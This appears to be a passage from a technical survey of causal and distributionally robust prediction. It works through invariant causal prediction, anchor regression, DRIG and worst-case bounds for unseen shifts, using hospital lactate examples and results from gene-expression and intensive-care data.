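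A likely reason is that several effects of $Y$ together can predict $Y$ so closely that a change in its equation barely alters the residuals. Suppose lactate had ten markers like $X_2$, each with independent noise. Regressing $Y$ on all ten leaves a residual variance of 0.095 in hospital A and 0.098 in hospital B, a difference that a test on a few hundred patients will often miss.

A violation of faithfulness lets a wrong subset pass even with unlimited data. Suppose hospital B also uses a different analyser for the marker, so that $X_2 = 1.3Y + \varepsilon_2$ there, where $\varepsilon_2$ has variance 1.3. The regression of $Y$ on $X_2$ then has slope 2/3 and residual variance 2/3 in both hospitals. The two changes cancel, $X_2$ is the only subset that passes, and the method again identifies an effect as a cause. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but a near cancellation is enough for the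 wrong subset to pass a test on a modest sample.

Using the wrong model in the test can have the same result, even without any intervention on $Y$. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct an example in which $Y$ depends nonlinearly on $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an effect of both $X_1$ and $Y$. A linear regression on $X_1$ alone fails the test because it cannot fit the curve. Adding $X_2$ happens to cancel the nonlinear part, so the only subset that passes contains an effect of $Y$.

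More flexible tests can reject the direct causes too often. Patel compared several on simulated data in which the direct causes were invariant by construction, so a test at the 5 per cent level should have rejected them 5 per cent of the time. In the linear simulations, one design rejected them 49 per cent of the time and another always did. The second design has to predict the environment from the predictors, which it can do almost perfectly when the environments differ strongly, but strong differences are also what makes the method informative. Patel's preferred test had error rates between 6 and 9 per cent.

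### Hidden confounders and the ancestor guarantee

With a hidden confounder, the returned variables may not be direct causes of $Y$. Peters and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that these variables are all ancestors of $Y$, meaning direct or indirect causes. The proof assumes that the graph, including the hidden variables and the environment, is acyclic and that the distribution is faithful to it. It also assumes a test that compares whole conditional distributions and makes no errors, so the guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data.

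If an invariant subset contains variables that are not ancestors of $Y$, one can remove them one at a time, starting with one that has no effects in the subset, and the subset stays invariant. Some invariant subset therefore contains only ancestors of $Y$, so the intersection of all invariant subsets does too.

Suppose a written protocol influences the dose, the dose affects lactate, and unmeasured severity affects both dose and lactate. The hospitals differ only in their protocols. The dose alone fails the test because patients on the same dose are sicker where the protocol is stricter. The protocol passes with or without the dose, so the method returns only the protocol. The protocol is an indirect cause of lactate, but the method misses the dose, which is a direct cause.

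If the hospitals differ in severity, which amounts to an intervention on $Y$, every subset fails under faithfulness.

Peters and colleagues propose a weaker test for settings with hidden confounders, which compares only the distributions of prediction errors. It preserves the guarantee for direct causes as long as the environments do not act on $Y$ or $H$. In the chain, hospital B does act on $Y$, and the test gives a false answer however much data there is. The difference $Y - X_2$ equals $-\varepsilon_2$, which has the same distribution in both hospitals, but no rule based on $X_1$ alone gives errors with the same distribution in both. The procedure therefore keeps $X_2$, with or without $X_1$, and wrongly reports the marker as a cause of lactate, although the marker remains a good predictor of it.

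### An intervention on $Y$ that first occurs at deployment

Now suppose $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 1 in both training hospitals, which differ only in how much their doses vary and how the marker responds to lactate. Given enough data, the procedure correctly returns $X_1$. If the analyst then uses the rule in hospital C, where the variance is 4, the rule's mean squared error rises from 1 to 4 without warning.

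The guarantee still holds because $X_1$ remains the only direct cause of $Y$ in hospital C. It concerns which variables are causes and does not bound the prediction error.

Holding out whole environments is a more direct check. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how much fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. Their intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 80 per cent of the time. They contained it in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for a random forest that used all predictors. Part of this advantage came from wider intervals, since the random forest's were typically much narrower. The check also covers only the kinds of change that already distinguish the continents in the data.

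### Working with data that include interventions on $Y$

Papers on invariant prediction still usually assume that no environment acts on the outcome. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026), for example, defines the outcome as a variable that is not subject to interventions.

Pfister and colleagues suggest removing all observations in which an intervention acted on $Y$. This requires knowing when each intervention took place and which variables it affected directly. An analyst who knows this can treat each variable in turn as the outcome and recover the whole causal graph, provided the remaining data are varied enough. In the chain, dropping hospital B leaves a single environment, so there is nothing to compare and the method returns an empty set. Any predictor found this way is meant only for environments where $Y$ works as it does in the remaining data.

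Peters and colleagues describe a version for analysts who don't know which environments to drop but know the maximum number. It keeps a subset of predictors if the subset is invariant across some sufficiently large group of environments. With nine hospital databases and interventions on $Y$ in at most two of them, the analyst tests each subset on all 36 groups of seven. The set of true causes still passes, but more wrong subsets may pass too, because each has 36 chances.

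Another option is to learn the intervention targets from the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes Joint Causal Inference, a framework that includes the environments as variables in the causal graph. An arrow from an environment to $Y$ then represents an intervention on $Y$, and the analyst can infer it along with the rest of the graph, under the framework's own assumptions.

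Du and colleagues use the changes in $Y$'s equation as a source of information. Suppose the effect of the dose on lactate is $\beta_e$ in hospital $e$, and all noise variances are 1 everywhere. The best prediction of the marker from the dose is $\beta_eX_1$. The best prediction of lactate from both is

$$\tfrac12\beta_eX_1 + \tfrac12X_2,$$

which is half the prediction of the marker plus half the marker itself. Both predictions change with $\beta_e$, but the relation between them does not. The relation disappears if the prediction of the marker leaves out the dose, because nothing then matches the changing coefficient of $X_1$. Du and colleagues therefore search for all such relations and identify the direct causes as the variables that each of them needs. In practice they count how often each variable appears and set a cutoff, since a single false relation would spoil a strict intersection.

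The proof requires a linear model with independent noise terms in which only $Y$'s equation changes. $Y$ must have at least one direct effect among the measured variables, and the coefficient of every direct cause must differ between at least two environments. The noise distributions must stay fixed, so the proof does not cover the change in variance in hospital B.

In simulations, the true causes got more votes than all other variables in about 80 per cent of datasets. On measurements of proteins in cells, the method ranked the known direct cause of one protein first with 200 to 600 observations per environment but not with 700. The protein result is only modest support for the method, because a sound method should not get worse with more data.

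Montagna and Locatello (*Causal learning with the invariance principle*, 2026) allow the noise to change but require the equations' functions to stay fixed. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables it contains. The method takes the gradient of the log density in each environment and subtracts each auxiliary gradient from the base one. This removes a term that depends only on the fixed functions. For a variable with no effects, such as $X_2$ in the chain, the ratio of the two differences depends only on that variable's own noise, so it is independent of all the other variables. The algorithm finds such a variable, removes it and repeats on the rest.

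This result assumes an acyclic graph, faithfulness and no hidden confounders. The functions must be smooth and jointly invertible, so that the measured variables determine the noise terms. Every noise term must shift, and the shifts in the two auxiliary environments must not cancel out. To apply the result to the chain, an analyst would need a third hospital, and the noise in the dose, the marker and lactate would all have to change. A change in the drug's effect, which Du and colleagues can use, would violate these assumptions.

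*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) also assumes fixed functions and notes that several models of gene-perturbation data do the same. The assumption is more plausible for a mild disturbance than for a deletion, which replaces a gene's equation.

Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on simulated data, with 3,000 observations per environment. Its average error in the causal order, on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (worst), was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Methods that use a single environment did no better than guessing. Neither this method nor that of Du and colleagues has a guarantee in the hospital example, where nobody measures severity.

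## Anchor regression and DRIG: protection limited to shifts seen in training

Invariant causal prediction first searches for causes and then uses them to predict, so it is of little use when every set of predictors fails its test. A family of regression methods avoids this search by fitting all the coefficients at once, and also allows hidden confounders. These methods keep the worst-case error low for shifts up to a chosen size, in directions along which the training hospitals already differ, but they don't aim for a finite error under shifts of any size.

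### The causal Dantzig

The forerunner of these methods still aimed at the causal coefficients. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, wanted to allow hidden confounders and to avoid testing every subset of predictors. They replaced the invariance of a conditional distribution with inner-product invariance. A vector of coefficients $b$ has this property if

$$E\big[X_k^e\,(Y^e - b^\top X^e)\big]$$

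is the same in every environment $e$, for each predictor $X_k$. With a hidden confounder this average is generally not zero, because the dose goes along with severity. It only has to be constant.

The causal coefficients $b^*$ have the property if the equations are linear and hospitals differ only through shifts that are added to the predictors' equations and are uncorrelated with the ordinary noise. Extra variation in the dose is then uncorrelated with the remainder $Y - b^{*\top}X$, so it doesn't change the average product.

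To estimate $b^*$ from two hospitals, let $G$ be the difference between their matrices $E[XX^\top]$ and $Z$ the difference between their vectors $E[XY]$. The estimate is $G^{-1}Z$, which is the least-squares formula with differences in place of moments. With one predictor, it is the ratio of differences that gave the slope of 3 in the earlier two-hospital example. Measurement error in the predictors, which biases ordinary regression estimates of causal effects, also cancels out if it has the same distribution in both hospitals.

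This result assumes that there are no interventions on $Y$ or $H$. A shift in severity changes the average product, which is why the two-hospital example gave 3 instead of the causal slope of 2. The assumption is slightly stricter than necessary. Shen and colleagues show that the causal coefficients keep the property when $Y$ shifts, if $Y$ does not affect any predictor and its shifts have the same average product with the predictors' shifts in every environment. The estimator can then still find $b^*$, but the shifts in $Y$ increase the error of predicting with $b^*$.

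### Anchor regression

Anchor regression lifts the ban by changing the goal. An anchor $A$ is a variable that influences the others and that none of them influences, such as the hospital or the year of admission. It may act on $X$, $Y$ or $H$. Write $r = Y - b^\top X$ for the prediction error, with $X$ and $Y$ centred at zero, and let $P_A r$ be the best linear prediction of $r$ from the anchor. If $A$ is a set of hospital indicators, $P_A r$ is simply the mean error in each patient's hospital. The method chooses $b$ to minimise

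$$E\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,E\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The first term is the variation in errors within hospitals. The second is the variation between hospitals' mean errors, and the tuning parameter $\gamma \ge 0$ sets its weight.

At $\gamma = 0$, differences between hospital means have no effect on the fit, which is equivalent to fitting a separate intercept for each hospital. At $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is pooled least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which returns the causal coefficients if the anchor acts only on the predictors and moves them in enough directions.

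*Anchor regression* has an example with a causal slope of 1. In the hospital setting, suppose half the hospitals prescribe one unit more than average ($A = 1$) and half one unit less ($A = -1$), with

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Minimising the objective gives the slope $1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. The table gives the error in a new hospital that prescribes at the average level, 1.8 units above it, or 5 units above it.

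| $\gamma$ | Slope | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| ∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope is best only in the last column. The rule with $\gamma = 5$ has a lower error than the causal slope for any shift up to about 3.5 units, which is three and a half times the distance from the average to either group of training hospitals.

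The theorem behind the method makes the bound exact. Let $M$ be the matrix that describes how the anchor enters the equations for $X$, $Y$ and $H$, and let $v$ be the shift in a new hospital. The objective equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts with

$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\,M\,E[AA^\top]\,M^\top.$$

For two symmetric matrices, $P \preceq Q$ means that $w^\top P w \le w^\top Q w$ for every vector $w$, so $Q$ is at least as large as $P$ in every direction. In the example, the condition allows shifts in the dose of up to $\sqrt\gamma$ units. In a direction where the anchor never moved the data, the bound is zero no matter how large $\gamma$ is.

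If the hospitals differ in severity instead, $A$ enters the equation for $H$ and not the one for $X$. The slope becomes $1 + 2(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which rises with $\gamma$ towards 3. At $\gamma = 5$ it is 2.71, and a shift of $t$ units in severity gives an error of $4.02 + 0.08t^2$, compared with $5 + 4t^2$ for the causal slope. *Anchor regression* also reports that the causal slope does worse than the other three rules at every strength of shift in $H$. A large $\gamma$ therefore leads to the causal slope only if the training hospitals differed in prescribing alone.

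The limit also shows that protection against shifts of unlimited size requires a $b$ that makes the mean error zero in every training hospital. The error then stays constant however far a new hospital moves in the same directions. Such a $b$ exists when the anchor moves the predictors in as many independent directions as it has components, even if the anchor also acts on $Y$ or $H$. This is plausible with nine databases and more than a hundred predictors, but with many hospitals and a few predictors, such a $b$ generally does not exist once the hospitals also differ in $Y$.

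$\gamma$ can be interpreted without a causal model. If $X$, $Y$ and a continuous anchor are jointly normal, anchor regression with $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. This helps an analyst who expects new hospitals to resemble the old ones. For a hospital from outside that population, the analyst still has to guess the size of the shift.

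### DRIG adds shifts in variance

Anchor regression uses only differences in means. If one hospital prescribes more erratically than another but gives the same average dose, the second term of its objective contains no trace of the difference. DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), the method of Shen and colleagues, compares whole mean squared errors instead. Let $R^e(b) = E[(Y^e - b^\top X^e)^2]$ be the error in environment $e$. DRIG minimises

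$$\min_e R^e(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e \Big(R^e(b) - \min_e R^e(b)\Big),$$

where the weights $\omega^e$ are non-negative and sum to 1. They can be equal or proportional to the number of patients.

The main theory assumes a reference environment, labelled 0, whose noise is no larger than that of any other environment in any direction. In a laboratory experiment, the untreated samples would be the reference environment. DRIG is least squares in the reference environment alone at $\gamma = 0$ and pooled least squares at $\gamma = 1$. With two environments, it approaches the causal Dantzig as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

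To state the robustness set, let $v$ now be the complete noise vector in the new hospital, with ordinary noise and any shift added together. It has one component for each predictor and one for $Y$. A hidden confounder has no component of its own and acts through the others. Let $S^e$ be the matrix of second moments of this vector in training environment $e$. DRIG minimises the worst-case error over all $v$ with

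$$E[vv^\top] \preceq S^0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega^e\,(S^e - S^0).$$

The proof uses the fact that the prediction error in a linear model is $w^\top v$, where $w$ depends only on $b$ and the fixed equations. The mean squared error is therefore $w^\top E[vv^\top]\,w$. It is largest over the set when $E[vv^\top]$ equals the right-hand side, and this maximum is the DRIG objective.

The corresponding set for anchor regression, when shifts are additive, is

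$$E[vv^\top] \preceq \sum_e \omega^e\,\big(S^e + (\gamma-1)\,\mu^e\mu^{e\top}\big),$$

where $\mu^e$ is the mean of the noise vector in environment $e$. Here $\gamma$ multiplies only the means. Two environments have two means, which span at most two directions however many predictors there are. A difference in variance can cover every direction at once, if every variable shifts with some independent variation. When environments differ only in their means, the two methods coincide.

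For $\gamma \ge 1$, the set of shifts DRIG protects against contains anchor regression's. This isn't necessarily an advantage, because guarding against shifts that never occur reduces accuracy, as it does for the causal predictor.

The sets involve unobserved noise terms, but the same ordering holds for the second moments of the measured variables $(X, Y)$. An analyst with enough labelled patients from a new hospital can therefore check whether the hospital lies inside DRIG's set without knowing the causal graph. The analyst can also check the requirement of a reference environment without the graph. When no environment qualifies, a weaker condition can still preserve the guarantee. Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 groups of three environments, none with a reference, and 3,480 met the weaker condition. They read this as evidence that the theory applies widely, though the exact guarantee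 was unavailable in about two thirds of the simulated cases.

### Shifts that no training hospital had

If no training environment acted on $Y$ or $H$, the row and column for $Y$ are zero in every difference $S^e - S^0$, and the condition on the $Y$ component reduces to $E[v_y^2] \le S^0_{yy}$. This bound doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so a new hospital with more noise in the equation for $Y$ lies outside the set for every $\gamma$, whether the extra noise comes from a new treatment or from more varied severity.

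The model with causal slope 2 illustrates what happens to such a hospital. Suppose the second training hospital adds a shift of mean square 1.25 to the dose alone, and the two hospitals have equal weights. DRIG's slope is then $2 + 0.5/(1 + 0.625\gamma)$. The table gives the error that each unit of mean-square shift in the dose equation adds. In the two confounder columns, the lactate equation also receives a shift of the same size, in the same direction in one column and the opposite direction in the other.

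| $\gamma$ | Slope | Shift in $X$ alone | Shift in $H$, same direction | Shift in $H$, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising $\gamma$ removes the sensitivity to prescribing. If a confounder pushes both equations the same way, however, raising $\gamma$ makes the added error four times as large. If the confounder pushes them in opposite ways, raising $\gamma$ helps, but only because the slope happens to move in a useful direction, and the added error never falls below 1 per unit. An independent shift in $Y$ still adds its full mean square whatever the slope. A cautious analyst who raises $\gamma$ may therefore make the predictor worse for the hospital where it will be used. Later work gives a lower bound on the error of any method under shifts in unseen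 directions.

### When training moves every variable

In the example from Shen and colleagues where DRIG reached a slope of 2.12, the training data do include shifts in the outcome. The second environment adds a random shift to both equations, with means 0.5 for $X$ and 0.1 for $Y$, and second moments 1.25 for $X$, 0.06 for $Y$ and 0.15 for their product. DRIG's limiting slope follows from these moments:

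$$2 + \frac{0.15}{1.25} = 2.12.$$

The test environment has a shift with $\alpha/2$ times these second moments, where $\alpha$ is its strength. A rule with slope $b$ then gains an error of

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[1.25(2-b)^2 + 0.3(2-b) + 0.06\Big].$$

At the causal slope this is $0.03\alpha$. At 2.12 it is $0.021\alpha$. Adding the error without a shift gives the following totals.

| Rule | Slope | Error at $\alpha = 0$ | Error at $\alpha = 10$ | Error at $\alpha = 100$ |
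|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.86 | 11.88 |
| Pooled least squares | 2.35 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 6.29 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.32 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 5.32 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 2.21 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 3.46 |
| DRIG, $\gamma \to \infty$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 2.99 |
| Causal slope | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 4.00 |

DRIG's limiting slope gives a lower error than the causal slope at every strength of shift. Covering this kind of shift slows the growth of the error by 30 per cent, but the error still grows without limit because part of the shift in $Y$ is unrelated to the shift in $X$. A single slope can cancel only the related part.

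With more predictors, the error can sometimes stop growing as the noise in the outcome increases. In the earlier chain from dose to lactate to blood marker, suppose hospital B has more noise in lactate than hospital A and also varies its doses more, but the means are the same. DRIG's coefficients approach 0 for the dose and 1 for the marker. The prediction error is then the marker's own noise, whose variance stays at 1 however noisy lactate becomes. Anchor regression uses only differences in means, so here it reduces to pooled least squares. If the variance of the noise in lactate is 1 in A, 4 in B and 100 in a new hospital, pooled least squares has a mean squared error of about 8.7 in the new hospital, and the causal predictor has one of 100.

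These coefficients are far from causal ones. In general, write $L = \sum_e \omega^e(S^e - S^0)$ for the average extra noise in training and $C$ for the matrix of total effects of each noise term on each variable. If the shifts move the predictors in every direction, DRIG's limit is

$$b^* + \big[(CLC^\top)_{XX}\big]^{-1}\big(C_{XX}L_{XY} + L_{YY}C_{XY}\big),$$

where the subscripts pick out the blocks for the predictors and the outcome. The second term is the limiting bias. $L_{XY}$ is nonzero when shifts in $X$ and $Y$ are correlated, as they are when a confounder shifts. $L_{YY}C_{XY}$ is nonzero when $Y$ shifts and has effects among the predictors. In the chain, the bias is $-1$ for the dose and $+1$ for the marker, and it is exactly what makes the rule robust.

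If $Y$ shifts independently and affects none of the predictors, DRIG has zero bias and recovers $b^*$ exactly, but its worst-case error still grows without bound as $\gamma$ increases. Shen and colleagues also show that the bias is small when there are many predictors, each only slightly affected by a few hidden variables, and the predictors shift much more strongly than $Y$ or $H$. These conditions help with estimating causal effects but don't determine how large the prediction error will be.

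### Evidence from gene activity and heart rates

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, from an experiment that suppressed one gene at a time. They used the ten most active genes, with one as the outcome and nine as predictors. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on a different one of the ten genes, including the outcome. In each test environment, the experimenters had intervened on a gene outside the ten, so the shift was in a hidden variable.

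Of the hundreds of these test environments, the evaluation used the 50 in which least squares fitted to untreated cells did worst. On these, DRIG's largest error fell as $\gamma$ rose, then levelled off once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression also improved, but its largest error stayed higher. Both did better than group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment and has no setting for shifts larger than those in training.

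This fits the theory, since the training interventions covered all ten measured genes and so gave DRIG shifts in many directions. However, the choice of test environments favors every alternative to least squares. In some individual test environments DRIG's error rose with $\gamma$ from the start, and in others it fell and then rose. Also, only the outcome gene had consistently higher variance under intervention than in untreated cells, so the untreated cells, which served as the reference environment, may not have had the smallest noise in every direction.

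The second experiment predicted a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The training data were 784 patients from four regions of the United States, none of which qualified as a reference environment. The test data were 67 patients from a Boston hospital. There were 31 predictors, 14 of which only recorded whether another measurement was missing. DRIG had a lower test error than pooled least squares over a range of $\gamma$, while anchor regression and group DRO brought no improvement. Because the test set was small and came from a single hospital, the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

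### Anchor regression across nine intensive care databases

The intensive care study by Londschien and colleagues is a far larger test. They trained on up to six of the nine databases and tested on one that was left out. The other three, including the Chinese children's hospital, served only as test data because they differed most from the rest. The anchor was the database a patient came from. Besides the linear method, they built a version from boosted decision trees, which sum many small trees to fit nonlinear relationships, but the robustness theorem does not cover this version.

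When the models predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, values of $\gamma$ above 1 reduced the tree model's mean squared error by about 1 per cent in four databases and about 3 per cent in the children's hospital. The linear model improved by 1 to 3 per cent in three databases. When the tree model predicted acute kidney injury, its score for ranking rare events improved by about 1 per cent in some databases and 4 per cent in the children's hospital.

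These gains look small, so Londschien and colleagues estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. In several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the unpenalised model. In the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the imported models, which makes the 3 per cent gain there less impressive.

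Choosing $\gamma$ was hard. The usual approach is to leave out one training database at a time and pick the $\gamma$ whose model best predicts the omitted database. This typically gave a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. When the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small was ten times as strong, the best $\gamma$ in the linear model was about a tenth as large, and existing theory doesn't explain why. The percentages above therefore describe what a well-chosen $\gamma$ can achieve, and a hospital without outcome data has no dependable way to choose one.

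The data also violated the method's assumptions. Errors varied between databases by much more than anchor regression could reduce them, which suggests that some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. In the linear model, that is a change in the noise of $Y$, which anchor regression's $\gamma$ does not affect. The method still helped when the anchor was a patient's diagnosis codes, even though staff usually assign these at the end of the stay, so they can't be a source of everything else. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to violated assumptions. It equally suggests that the gains may come from a mechanism outside the theorem, such as a useful form of general regularisation.

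### What a few patients from the new hospital add

If the new hospital has some data, DRIG-A can use it to choose the weights and $\gamma$ together, so the analyst no longer has to guess $\gamma$. The method takes the reference environment's matrix of second moments, adds non-negative multiples of the differences seen in training, and picks the multiples that bring the result closest to the new hospital's matrix. Only patients with known outcomes inform the entries that involve $Y$, but the method can run on the predictors' entries alone, which don't require outcomes.

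Running DRIG-A without outcomes is risky because the doses look the same whether looser prescribing or more varied severity caused their spread. In the earlier case where the training hospitals differed only in their doses, DRIG-A chooses a slope of 2.05 if a new hospital's doses have a mean square of 10 instead of 1. As the earlier table showed, this is the best slope if looser prescribing caused the spread. If more varied severity caused it and pushed both equations equally in the same direction, the best slope is 2.95, and DRIG-A's choice gives an error of about 9.1, compared with 0.975 for the best slope.

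The difference is visible in outcome data, but DRIG-A can't fully use them here. Its weights only mix the shifts seen in training, so its slope must lie between 2 and 2.5. DRIG-A+ replaces the single $\gamma$ with a matrix $\Gamma_x$ for the predictors and a separate number $\gamma_y$ for the outcome. It sets $\Gamma_x$ so that the predictors' second moments match those of the new hospital, which requires data from many patients but not their outcomes. It then estimates $\gamma_y$ from the patients whose outcomes are known. With a small labelled sample, its slope can reach 2.95 in this example, which no value of $\gamma$ could give.

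The method needs less labelled data because it estimates only one number from the outcomes, while least squares on 100 predictors estimates 100. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG-A+ has a lower expected error than least squares on the new hospital's data when unlabelled patients are plentiful and labelled ones are scarce, under a condition on how far the new hospital's relation between $X$ and $Y$ has shifted. In the gene experiment they pooled the 50 test environments into one target. With a fairly small labelled sample, both adaptive methods beat all the methods that used training data alone, and DRIG-A+ did best. Its lead over least squares on the labelled sample shrank as that sample grew.

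Once $\Gamma_x$ is fixed, $\gamma_y$ is a single number, so with several predictors it can only scale one pattern of change in the products of $X$ and $Y$, which comes from the training data. If a new confounder changes the products of $Y$ with heart rate and blood pressure in a different proportion, DRIG-A+ can correct only part of the error. Least squares on local data doesn't have this restriction, but it needs many more patients.

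Londschien and colleagues adapt their models more simply, by refitting the coefficients on local patients with a penalty for moving away from the imported ones. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. It was best to use the imported model unchanged with very few local patients, refit it with more, and ignore the outside data with many. For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For lactate and creatinine in the children's hospital, they were as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

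## Gene-knockout data with shifts in directions never seen in training

Anchor regression and DRIG limit the worst-case error only along directions in which the training environments already differ. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out how well any method can do when a new environment also shifts in other directions. In their linear model, environments differ only by a shift $v$ added to the predictors:

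$$X = \eta + v, \qquad Y = b^{*\top}X + \xi.$$

The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, because a hidden confounder can contribute to both. Their joint distribution and the causal coefficients $b^*$ are the same in every environment, and $v$ is independent of the noise. One training environment, the reference, has no shift.

### What the training data leave open

The seen subspace $\mathcal S$ consists of all directions in which the training environments shift the predictors, in mean or in variance, and is formally the range of $\sum_e E[v^ev^{e\top}]$. A direction can combine several predictors. For example, in the earlier chain from dose to lactate to blood marker, a change in prescribing moves the dose and the marker equally, so the seen direction is their sum and the unseen direction is their difference.

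Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $\eta$, and $k$ the vector of covariances between $\eta$ and $\xi$, so that $E[XY] = \Sigma b^* + k$ in the reference environment. The causal Dantzig identifies the part of $b^*$ that lies in $\mathcal S$ by comparing second moments between environments.

The training data do not determine the rest of $b^*$. If $a$ is any vector orthogonal to $\mathcal S$, then $E[v^ev^{e\top}]\,a = 0$ in every training environment. The coefficients $b^* + a$ therefore fit the training data exactly as well as $b^*$, provided that $k$ changes to $k - \Sigma a$ and the variance of $\xi$ changes to match. More patients from the same hospitals would not help to distinguish the two using means, variances and covariances, which are all that the squared error of a linear rule depends on.

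Suppose the predictors of lactate $Y$ are the vasopressor dose $X_1$ and the volume of intravenous fluid $X_2$. The training hospitals prescribe different doses but share one protocol for fluids. The data show that the causal effect of the dose is 1 and that severity does not confound it. In the reference hospital, the two predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The remainder $Y - X_1$ also has variance 1 in that hospital, and its covariance with $X_2$ is 0.5.

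Least squares gives fluid a weight of 0.5, but the data are compatible with very different causal effects. Fluid may raise lactate by 0.5 per unit if there is no confounding. It may have no effect if the association arises only because sicker patients get more fluid. It may even lower lactate by 1 per unit if the link between fluid and severity is strong enough to hide the benefit.

### The price of an unseen direction

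If the unknown effect could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error would be infinite. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the length of the vector $b^*$ is at most some constant $C$. Write $b_{\mathcal S}$ for the identified part. The unidentified part then has length at most

$$C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert b_{\mathcal S}\rVert^2}.$$

In the example, $b_{\mathcal S} = (1, 0)$. With $C = 2$, this gives $C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt3$, so the effect of fluid lies between $-1.73$ and $1.73$.

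The analyst also has to limit the shifts in the new environment. The assumed limit is

$$E[vv^\top] \preceq \gamma M + \gamma' RR^\top,$$

where $M$ covers only seen directions and the columns of $R$ are unseen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The worst-case robust risk of a rule $b$ is its largest mean squared error over all shifts within this limit and all models that fit the training data. Kostin and colleagues prove that it equals

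$$R^0(b) + \gamma\,(b_{\mathcal S}-b)^\top M\,(b_{\mathcal S}-b) + \gamma'\big(C_{\text{ker}} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $R^0(b)$ is the error in the reference environment.

In the example, the last term comes from the error added by a new hospital. If its fluid volumes have an extra mean square of $\gamma'$, the error grows by $\gamma'(b_2^* - b_2)^2$. The analyst chooses $b_2$ without knowing the effect $b_2^*$. In the worst case, $b_2^*$ has size $\sqrt3$ and the opposite sign to $b_2$, so the added error is $\gamma'(\sqrt3 + |b_2|)^2$.

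This term is at least $\gamma' C_{\text{ker}}^2$ for every rule, so even the lowest achievable worst-case error grows linearly with $\gamma'$. In the example, the unavoidable slope is 3, while a rule that gives fluid a weight of 0.5 has a slope of $(\sqrt3 + 0.5)^2 \approx 4.98$. The table gives worst-case errors for rules that all use the correct weight of 1 on the dose.

| $\gamma'$ | Weight 0 on fluid | Weight 0.5 on fluid | Best weight | Error of best weight |
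|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.73 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 28.00 | 45.59 | 0 | 28.00 |

Once $\gamma'$ passes about 0.29, the best rule gives fluid no weight. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule gives no weight to the unseen directions when shifts are large enough. Their formula for this threshold is conservative and gives 0.58 here.

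Ignoring fluid guards against the worst model that fits, but it can increase the error. If fluid raises lactate by 0.5, the least-squares rule has an error of 0.75 however much fluid policies vary, while the rule that ignores fluid has an error of 3.25 when $\gamma' = 9$.

The slope of 3 also depends on $C$, which the analyst has to choose. The training data show only that $C$ is at least 1. With $C = 3$, the unavoidable slope would be 8. The length of $b^*$ depends on the units of the predictors, so a single bound makes sense only if the predictors are on comparable scales.

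One more training hospital, with a different fluid protocol, would make the effect of fluid identifiable. The causal rule's error would then be at most 5.73 for any shift in fluid, even if the effect turned out to be the least favourable one. Without that hospital, the best guarantee at $\gamma' = 9$ is an error of at most 28, and it gets worse as $\gamma'$ grows. Kostin and colleagues suggest using their theory to choose the next experiment, by finding the intervention that would most reduce a rule's worst-case error.

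### How the existing methods compare

The objectives of anchor regression and DRIG do not limit the weight on unseen directions. In the fluid example, both methods give fluid a weight of 0.5 for every value of $\gamma$, as pooled least squares does, so all three have a slope of 4.98. The methods would still differ along the seen direction if the dose were confounded.

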